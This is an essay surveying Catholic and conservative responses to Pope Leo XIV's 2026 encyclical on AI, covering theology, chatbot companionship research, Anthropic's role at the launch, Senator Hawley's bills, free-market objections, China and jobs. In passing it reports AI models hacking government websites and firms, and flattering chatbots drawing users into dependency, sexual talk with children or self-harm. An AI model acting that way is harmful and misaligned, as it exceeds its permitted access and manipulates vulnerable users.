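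The claim about recombination has also become harder to defend as a statement about what AI can do, because a system that solves an open Erdős problem has produced something nobody had written down. R.J. Snell, who also writes for Public Discourse, made a riskier argument. Zeale's *Catholic Analyst on AI Failures* reports that he expects AI to fall short of its promises, leading thoughtful people to reject its makers' whole view of the mind. If AI keeps succeeding, the same reasoning will lead people to accept that view. But mathematical results are evidence of capability and provide little evidence about inner life, since a proof is just as correct whether or not its author experienced anything while finding it.

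### Levin, the traditionalists and the missing argument

Yuval Levin, a Jewish conservative writer, criticizes Leo's account of AI in *Idols of the Valley*, published in The New Atlantis. He admires Leo's moral teaching and shares much of his view of the person. But he points out that Leo says in paragraph 99 that nobody can give a single definition of AI, then confidently lists what it lacks, including experience, a body, conscience and understanding. Levin finds this "too confident given his inability to even define his subject". Leo also concedes that even the designers of these systems only partly understand how they work.

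Leo denies in the same tone that AI has a body, a life history, feelings or understanding. Levin's objection is strong against the denials of feeling and understanding but weak against the other two. An engineer who cannot explain a model's answer still knows that the model has no body and never had a childhood. Whether it feels anything is much harder to say, because scientists have no agreed test for feeling, even in some animals.

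Levin sees AI as a breakthrough in language, because people can now direct computers in plain English instead of code. The models extend patterns in human writing, which are also patterns of human thought. He asks whether extending them might be a kind of thinking, and whether human thinking is more than a language game. He shares Leo's intuitions but wants the pope to argue for them.

He also wanted Leo to say much more about idolatry, and calls it "frankly staggering" that profit is the only idol Leo names. AI has in a way reversed God's punishment at Babel by removing the barriers between languages, and some of its builders now wonder whether they are making a god. Levin quotes Psalm 115, in which idols have mouths but cannot speak, and their makers become like them. He argues that idols have always offered shortcuts, and that AI offers the results of effort without the effort that forms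 a person.

Leo's practical advice is similar, since he also warns about how easily AI produces results. But Levin's version explains more. Suppose a man asks a free chatbot to write his speech for his daughter's wedding. Nobody profits from him, and he knows he is using a machine. He still misses out on the evening he would have spent thinking about his daughter, and "idolatry of profit" does not describe what went wrong.

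Traditionalist Catholics, who regret many changes in the Church since the Second Vatican Council, accept Leo's denials but think he gives the wrong reason for them. *A Long, Confusing Encyclical That Puts the Faith at Risk* (2026), which the campaign group TFP first published, quotes two Italian critics. Roberto de Mattei says that AI differs from human beings mainly because it has no rational soul, the source of all understanding, and that its lack of feelings, relationships and bodily memory matters less. Stefano Fontana blames existentialist philosophy for the encyclical's language of experience.

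De Mattei has found a weakness, since engineers can hope to give a machine a body and a history of relationships. A writer in UnHerd, a British website, makes a milder version of the complaint. He praises the encyclical warmly but says it treats the Catholic account of the intellect "too briefly and hazily" to affect the debate about AI consciousness.

National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul* sets out the argument that de Mattei wanted. According to the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, intellect and will belong to a spiritual soul, and God creates each such soul directly. On this view, no company can make a soul, so no AI can ever think, understand or choose. But Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that God could give a soul to a machine if he wished. Followers of Aquinas can answer that a soul is what makes a living body alive, so a machine, which is not an organism,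 could not have one. That answer is consistent, but an unbeliever would have to accept still more of Aquinas's philosophy to agree with it.

The encyclical has traditionalist defenders too. A writer for OnePeterFive, a traditionalist website, thinks that principles from Aquinas govern the whole text, especially through its first two chapters, and limit the harm its looser slogans can do. TFP objected to Leo's statement that the Church does not claim a monopoly on truth, but the writer replies that Catholics have always believed pagans such as Aristotle and Cicero could know moral truths by reason. He also approves of Leo's explanation of "infinite dignity". To him, a 2024 Vatican text seemed to make human nature itself infinite, whereas Leo says that God's love for each person is infinite. These are good replies on doctrine, but he does not discuss how people differ from machines, so de Mattei's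 criticism stands.

The Vatican's earlier note *Antiqua et Nova* had already given most of the missing reasoning in its account of intellect and the soul. That should largely satisfy de Mattei, though he could still wish Leo had repeated it. Even a conservative who had been very critical of the Vatican's doctrinal office called the note "quite good" in *The Catholic Artificial Intelligence Moment* (2025), an essay in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*.

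The note also contains much of what Levin asked for. It describes the main types of AI and how they work, and gives reasons for denying that AI understands. Leo could have repeated some of this, but Hochschild's reading suggests one excuse for him, which is that a pope writing mainly about social teaching does not have to give readers a theory of machines. Leo's appeal to experience is a weaker argument than one from the soul, but it reached more readers. Anyone can recognise the difference between a friend who has suffered and a program that describes suffering, while an argument from the soul persuades mostly those who already believe in souls.

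### Chatbots that imitate friendship

Ned Desmond, who describes himself as a "conservatively inclined Catholic" in Silicon Valley, has the opposite reaction to paragraph 99. In First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, he calls the paragraph an anchor for pastoral teaching. Paragraph 100 dismays him because Leo says there that a machine's imitation of advice, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful". Desmond thinks this amounts to telling Catholics that such relationships are harmless. He says that flattering chatbots have ensnared millions of people, with some cases ending in psychosis or suicide, and that OpenAI uses these terms in its own research.

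The harms Desmond lists are serious, but a company's use of the words does not show how often its product causes them. He is also unfair to Leo, who goes on to warn that people may "lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". Leo claims that chatbots sometimes help and can still do damage over time, which researchers can test.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT with 981 adults, run by researchers from MIT and from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging one, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely than at the start, but socialised less with other people. Those who used the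 chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the rest.

The trial cannot show that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but let people decide how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so average loneliness might have fallen anyway. ChatGPT is a general assistant, while the products that worry Desmond most are designed to act as friends or lovers. Still, people felt a little better and saw a little less of each other, a pattern that could go unnoticed for years. These results fit Leo's mixed judgment better than Desmond's wholly negative one.

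The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle, whose latest book a Public Discourse reviewer recommends as a place to begin, holds a similar view. According to MIT News, she told NPR that relationships with chatbots can be beneficial but may set unrealistic expectations for human ones. She said AI offers "the illusion of intimacy without the demands". The Crisis essay compares chatbots with pets and says there is nothing wrong with loving a dog, as long as the owner does not treat it as a child. Turkle's remark suggests where that comparison fails. A dog has to be fed and walked, so its owner must attend to something other than himself, while a chatbot needs nothing from its user.

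Desmond wants companies to change the product. He quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who says developers deliberately create the illusion of an inner life and should remove it. Cooperman (2026) reports in *Artificial Intimacy* that Turkle objects to programs that say "I", which she calls a deception. Leo could accept a rule like that without withdrawing his concession, since a chatbot can give a lonely man useful advice about joining a choir without pretending to be fond of him.

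### Anthropic at the launch

Desmond also thinks the encyclical spends too much time on progressive concerns such as data centres, the pay of data labellers in Africa and bias in AI models. He grants that many of these problems are real but calls them "adjacent, not central", though a labeller who watches violent videos all day might disagree. His better point is that chatbots pull on the emotions of almost everyone who uses them, and Leo gives that only a small part of a very long text.

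Desmond saw a related mistake in the choice of Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to speak at the launch. Religion News Service's *A Pope, an AI founder and the most important document* (2026) had called the event unprecedented a week in advance. Raymond de Souza, a Canadian priest, describes the staging in First Things' *The Calculated Spectacle Behind Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Vatican department heads normally present an encyclical to journalists. This time the pope presided over an audience of mostly Vatican officials, he and Olah spoke in English, and journalists could not ask questions.

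Desmond thought the invitation rewarded Anthropic for courting religious leaders and gave Silicon Valley the embrace of "the world's leading moral authority". The UnHerd writer was more amused than angry. Olah had said AI models show "evidence of introspection", and the writer wished reading the encyclical had embarrassed him into cutting the line. "Introspection" can simply mean that a model reports accurately on its own internal processing, which would not show that it feels anything. But people who heard the word at a papal event could easily have taken it to mean more.

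Anthony Shoplik defends the invitation in Genealogies of Modernity's *Pathways, May 2026* (2026), arguing that the Church will have more influence on AI if it talks to the people who build the technology. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* notes that Church leaders had already been meeting executives from firms such as Google for nearly a decade. Desmond offers no evidence that Anthropic softened the text, and Leo's warning against a morality "determined by a few" applies to Anthropic as much as to its rivals. Still, the company got valuable publicity immediately, but any influence the Church gained will take years to show.

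One question de Souza says journalists had no chance to ask is whether Catholic schools should let students use AI. Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine The Lamp, thinks Leo should have answered it. In The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, he calls the encyclical "not compelling" and says it is not really against AI. He thinks it would not make a programmer doubt his industry or stop a schoolboy from using a machine to summarise his reading. Walther asks what the glory of being human can mean if not that people should read, write and think for themselves. He wishes the pope had restricted AI in Catholic schools, or at least required handwritten exams.

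Walther went further in the New York Times, where, as Shoplik reports, he called AI an evil that everyone should reject. Shoplik shares the intuition but says that Walther never explains what makes AI evil. Like Walther, Shoplik wants Catholic schools to prohibit AI, but he thinks that under subsidiarity parents and schools should impose the ban themselves, because they will design it better and be more involved in enforcing it. That is reasonable, though a single school will struggle if its pupils use chatbots at home and its competitors allow them in class. Under subsidiarity, larger bodies should also help smaller ones, so a bishop could supply a model policy and let each school adapt it. Walther concludes that lay Catholics will have to act without waiting for Rome, and Shoplik thinks Leo was asking them to do roughly that.

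## Conservatives divided over jobs, regulation and national power

Republican politicians also responded to the encyclical, and they disagree about laws as well as ideas. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants the government to restrain AI companies to protect workers, towns and children. President Trump and much of the party want those companies to move fast to keep America ahead of China. Free-market economists add that heavy regulation would hurt the poor, whom Leo particularly wants to help.

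### Hawley's case for restraint

Hawley, a Protestant, begins First Things' *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* with the Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts in 1630. Their leader, John Winthrop, contrasted the liberty to do whatever one likes, which lets the strong oppress the weak, with the liberty to do what is "good, just, and honest". Hawley argues that Americans have often shaped their economy by the second kind. Lincoln's Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres to any citizen willing to work them, and the labour movement won the eight-hour day by insisting that a worker has a family and a Sabbath. Hawley gave a speech with much the same wording to American Compass, a conservative group critical of free-market orthodoxy, according to his Senate office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

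Hawley mentions Leo only near the end, as someone who had just "pressed this very message", but the two agree closely about work. Both deny that a government income can replace it, and Hawley says that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem and degrades him.

Hawley's remedies are stricter than Leo's. He would let AI assist commercial drivers but never replace them, and he would allow only humans to dispense medication, provide personal counselling or argue in court. He would also give workers rights over how their employers use AI. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 152 that protecting jobs must be the "general rule", but he also wants technology to relieve people of dangerous and repetitive tasks. Long-distance lorry driving is dangerous and repetitive, but many men without degrees support a family by doing it. Hawley does not discuss the possibility that driverless lorries could turn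 out to crash much less often, in which case his rule would lead to avoidable deaths.

Hawley and Leo also disagree about whether technology is neutral. Hawley says AI "is not inherently anything", while Leo says technology always takes on the character of its makers. Hawley's own evidence supports Leo's view, because the harm he describes was built into the chatbots before any child used them. He cites leaked guidelines in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and he says the company did this to keep its users.

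Hawley would forbid new data centres until the companies agree to supply their own power and protect household electricity prices and local water. He cites Festus, Missouri, a river town of about 12,000 people, where hundreds of residents went to a council meeting to ask who would pay for the power and what would happen to their water. The council approved the $6 billion project anyway, and a week later every incumbent up for re-election lost. Ned Desmond had called data centres a progressive concern, but Festus voters apparently saw the project as a local issue.

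Hawley's best-known AI bill, the GUARD Act, is older than the essay. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and punish companies whose chatbots engage children sexually or encourage them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Parents had told Hawley's subcommittee about teenage sons who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 22–0 in April 2026. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups object that its language is too broad. In June, Hawley complained of pressure to keep the bill from a vote of the full Senate and blamed the technology companies (Hawley, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, 2026).

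A newer bill is closer to the encyclical's demand that someone be held responsible for what AI does. In September 2026, after companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other firms, Hawley announced legislation to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling AI agents "a product" and reports his argument that reckless developers should therefore pay for the damage. At Hawley's hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which makes them hard to apply when a machine does the hacking. He wanted Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody was careless.

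### The free-market case

The Acton Institute is a free-market think tank in Michigan co-founded by a Catholic priest. Its chief operating officer, Stephen Barrows, largely welcomed Leo's economics in *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He thinks economic progress inevitably displaces some workers, but says economists must do more than show that AI raises productivity, because each displaced worker is a particular person whom others have a duty to help. He says little about Leo's proposals for taxation and international rules, the parts a free-market economist would find hardest to accept.

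Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, accepts Leo's moral aims but argues that Leo has chosen the wrong means. In *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing* (2026), a policy brief, Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that people notice immediately when a machine replaces a worker, while the benefits are spread thinly and take longer to appear. Prices fall, new businesses open, and workers with better tools can earn more. Poor households gain most from cheaper necessities because they spend more of their income on them. He argues that regulation delaying AI tutors would hurt poor families more, because rich parents would still hire human tutors.

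Abbott argues similarly that higher taxes on the wealthy can discourage the risky investments that raise wages later, and that rules making employees expensive or hard to dismiss protect people who already have jobs at the expense of school-leavers looking for their first. He also draws on public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and regulators respond to their own interests much as businessmen do. Regulators may hope to work for the companies they supervise, and large companies can afford more lobbyists than small ones.

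This is a good argument for checking what a rule will do before passing it. But Abbott exaggerates when he says Leo ignores government failure, since Leo complains in paragraph 109 that "regulatory influence" is in the hands of a few. Abbott's optimism about wages also depends on employers still needing people. Better tools raise a worker's pay when someone has to use them. If AI can do the whole job, the savings may go to customers and shareholders, and the worker benefits only if prices fall faster than her income. Leo asks for fair distribution from the start partly because he does not trust growth to reach the poor by itself.

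### Competition with China

For most Republican politicians, China is a more important reason to avoid regulation than economic theory. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst of Iowa said America must not fall behind. In September, Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Patriot Post's *The AI Encyclical and Our Choice to Make* takes Leo's warning seriously but still compares restrictions during the AI race to "tying one arm behind our backs".

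Catholics can make this case in Leo's own terms. He warns that whoever controls AI will build their moral outlook into it. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the outlook that spreads may be that of the Chinese Communist Party, which jails dissidents and supervises what priests preach. Leo wants countries to agree on a shared framework, but he does not explain what one country should do while another refuses. In paragraph 205 he condemns political "realism" for resigning people to war. That does not answer a senator who prefers peace but doubts that Beijing would keep an agreement.

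The argument about competition with China is strong against laws that slow the development of advanced models, but much weaker against most of what Leo and Hawley want. America would not lose its lead by keeping 13-year-olds away from AI companions. In paragraph 106 Leo asks for a slower pace "in adopting AI", which would affect hospitals and employers more directly than laboratories, though it could also reduce the laboratories' revenue. Hawley's conditions on data centres could slow development more, because training models takes enormous amounts of power. His liability bill might even make the country stronger, since an American model that breaks into American government websites does little to help the country compete with China.

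The Catholic theologian Charles Camosy defends Leo's restraint in the Washington Examiner's *The AI arms race*. He agrees that countries are already in a worldwide escalation but denies that they have to stay in it. He mentions a Japanese company that says it nearly matched one of the best American models by switching between publicly available ones. If rivals can catch up this way, racing ahead will give America a shorter lead than supporters of the race hope. They could reply that the government should guard the technology better, but that is also a form of regulation.

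### The Trump administration and Republican voters

Administration officials differed in their responses. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Reignites Feud With the Pope* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Fox News he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope". Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic and a supporter of AI, told NBC News that what he had read sounded "very profound", though he had read only "bits and pieces", according to the Jesuit magazine America. The administration had already quarrelled with Leo over his opposition to the Iran war, during which Vance said it would sometimes be best for the Vatican to "stick to matters of morality" (recalled in National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance*, 2026).

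Vance and Burgum differ more in tone than in policy, and neither called for new rules. Vance said that moral principles never change but their application does, which lets him admire Leo's principles while rejecting all his proposals. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* looks for common ground but concedes that the administration's military use of AI and its deregulation are hard to reconcile with the encyclical.

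Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" in September. Two weeks later, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values that he described as "morally binding". Like the Rome Call, the commitment relies on companies to keep a promise. Some Republicans in Congress wanted more. Jay Obernolte of California was promoting a broad AI bill with a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas had co-sponsored one requiring a "kill switch" that a human can use.

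Technology investors had been ruder about the pope than anyone in the cabinet. In November 2025, after Leo urged AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted a meme that showed a journalist looking sceptical. He deleted it after a backlash, as Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) reported. The meme contained no argument, but TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford, quotes him as claiming elsewhere that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". That is plausible for a system that finds new drugs but not for every use of AI, and moral discernment would include distinguishing between such uses.

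Republican voters seem closer to Hawley than to Andreessen. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, a week before the encyclical appeared. It found that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought AI regulation should put protecting public interests ahead of promoting innovation. But the question did not mention China or any downside of regulation, so the answers show a general preference rather than support for a particular bill. The parties were further apart on working with other countries. Six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate.

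### Phillips on human limits and the United Nations

Jacob Phillips, a Catholic theologian who teaches in London, shares the Republican voters' distrust of international bodies but admires the encyclical. In *A Boomer, But An Augustinian*, published in First Things, he reads Babel as an attempt to escape being a creature. He takes Leo to mean that limits are part of human dignity and that people should cherish them, because creatures who can suffer, love and lose one another can also enter into communion with God. Phillips saw the opposite attitude when AI arrived at his university, where staff were told that questioning it was futile and that they could only embrace it. He thinks Leo offers families and schools an "antidote", which is to ask whether each new tool serves human dignity and the common good.

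Phillips bases his praise for Leo on Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who divided humanity into the City of God, united by love of God, and the City of Man, ruled by pride and self-love. Augustine's opponent Pelagius taught that people could become good largely by their own efforts. Phillips sees a political version of this error in anyone who expects a government or a movement to build heaven on earth. He says Leo avoids it by treating the heavenly Jerusalem as a gift from God that no political programme can bring about.

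Phillips therefore finds it odd that Leo thinks so well of "transnational institutions". He doubts that the United Nations can safeguard human nature, given its positions on abortion and gender, and suspects that global projects can also express the "culture of power" that Leo condemns. Leo fears that technology will make everyone the same, and Phillips says many populist movements fear that global institutions will do so. He suggests that the difference may be generational. The encyclical draws heavily on *Gaudium et Spes*, a 1960s document of the Second Vatican Council, which the young Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, thought risked seeming "downright Pelagian" in its optimism.

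Phillips has good reason to watch what the UN does with any new authority. But his objection does not rule out international rules, since governments could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without giving the UN any say over abortion. An Augustinian also has to distrust nations, which belong to the City of Man as much as the UN does. Leo is less naive about international institutions than Phillips implies, because he admits in paragraph 201 that they have "structural limits" and need reform.

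In *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, Daniel McCarthy, who edits the conservative review Modern Age, proposes a more definite alternative, which is regulation by the president. He agrees that AI companies must answer to public authority and that people should know whose ethics the machines follow, but he thinks the story of the Tower of Babel fits the UN at least as well as AI. Only a president, he argues, can act fast enough to keep up with the technology and still claim the authority of a national election. McCarthy is right that committees are slow, but his plan needs a president who wants to regulate AI, and Trump spent the following September warning against regulating it.

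### Whether a pope has standing on technology policy

Burgum's joke raises a serious question about what popes are competent to judge. Leo answers it in paragraphs 18 to 27, in his first chapter. He says that the Church does not take over the functions of the state, that its social teaching is not a collection of "technical solutions", and that on many specific questions it offers no definitive opinion. But he does claim the right to judge how technology affects people, and it is hard to see why he should not have it. Whether a machine may decide to kill someone is a moral question, so Leo could answer it even if he followed Vance's advice to stick to morality.

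Leo's practical recommendations, which include taxing the wealthy more and supplementing Gross Domestic Product with other measures of progress, are harder to defend in this way. Abbott's objection is more careful than Burgum's. He grants that theology can show that the poor deserve concern, and says only that it cannot show whether a minimum-wage law will help them. Abbott is right, and Leo has no special knowledge of such things, but that is a reason to argue with Leo's recommendations, not to tell him to be quiet. Catholics can treat Leo's concern for displaced workers as teaching, and his tax policy as advice they may reject for good economic reasons.

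### Whether subsidiarity favours regulation

Both sides appeal to subsidiarity, the principle of favouring smaller bodies over larger ones. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that is not specifically conservative, says in *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) that the Church has traditionally used the principle to limit the state, not private companies, and so finds Leo's call for international regulation "curious". Richards expects that centralised global regulation would "almost surely become a tool of the powerful". He recalls that IBM and Microsoft joined the Vatican in 2020 in calling for new forms of regulation, and suspects that large companies like rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

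In paragraph 71, Leo writes that in the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but the large companies that decide who gets access and what people see. ITIF quotes what he says about the companies' power over everyday life but omits what he says about the State. If Leo is right, a government that restrains a dominant platform may be protecting families and schools from a larger body, as subsidiarity requires.

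ITIF's better reply is that no company dominates AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek compete with much larger firms, and even the chip maker Nvidia has rivals. Competition limits what a company can charge, but it does less for a parent whose child's school has already chosen a chatbot, or for a job applicant who cannot choose which program reads her application. ITIF also argues that earlier popes accepted large firms, quoting a phrase about "monopoly privilege" from Pius XI's 1931 encyclical. But Pius was describing the officially recognised unions and employers' associations of Fascist Italy, not big companies.

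Subsidiarity therefore supports some regulations and opposes others, depending on who gains the power to decide. A law that lets a school inspect its tutoring program and switch to another gives power to the school, while a global licensing board would move decisions further away from it. Abbott himself recommends interoperability, which means that different companies' systems work together so customers can switch between them. Governments sometimes have to force companies to allow this.

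Subsidiarity is also awkward for the Trump administration, which has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI. A single national rule is convenient for companies, and it may be necessary for the most dangerous models, whose effects cross state borders. But conservatives who cite subsidiarity against the United Nations should explain why the federal government may overrule Missouri on chatbots for children.

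### Whether the job losses are real

Richards calls the prediction of mass unemployment "at best, a conjecture", while Hawley says workers' fear of AI is "not just perception". Hawley's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites a report in The Economist that nearly one in five American workers thinks AI or automation is likely to replace them, but that measures only how worried workers are. He also cites the International Monetary Fund's estimate that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, but workers can be exposed because AI helps them, like a doctor who uses it to read more scans, or because it replaces them, like a translator who loses all her clients.

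His strongest source is the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which warned that "we may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement". Its economists found that unemployment had risen more in the occupations most exposed to AI, as one would expect if AI were replacing people. But many of these are computing jobs, and technology companies had other reasons to cut back in the same years, including higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

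Richards is therefore right that mass unemployment is a forecast, though a forecast can be worth acting on. But he is a little hard on Leo, who writes in paragraph 151 of a "legitimate fear" of rapid job losses "in some contexts" and does not say that they are certain. Past automation usually created new work because machines could not do many tasks. If AI makes contracts much cheaper, for example, more small businesses will buy them, and lawyers may end up with more work checking them. But if AI soon learns to do the checking as well, that extra work will not last. Economists cannot determine from studying earlier machines how quickly AI will learn to do such work.

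Even if Abbott is right about total employment, some people will lose a great deal. Hawley grants that automation may create opportunities elsewhere, but calls this "cold comfort" to workers who cannot easily move or whose skills have lost their value. In paragraph 156, Leo asks companies to plan for retraining before the jobs disappear, so that workers do not bear the whole burden. This is sensible if job losses are moderate, but it would do little if AI learned the new jobs as fast as people could train for them.

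Companies can shrink without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. A law against dismissals would protect existing staff but wouldn't help a graduate who never gets an interview, the outsider Abbott worries about. Another of Hawley's bills, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make large employers report the jobs they cut or leave unfilled because of AI. Supporters and critics of the encyclical could both use those figures, although companies would have to judge which losses AI had caused.
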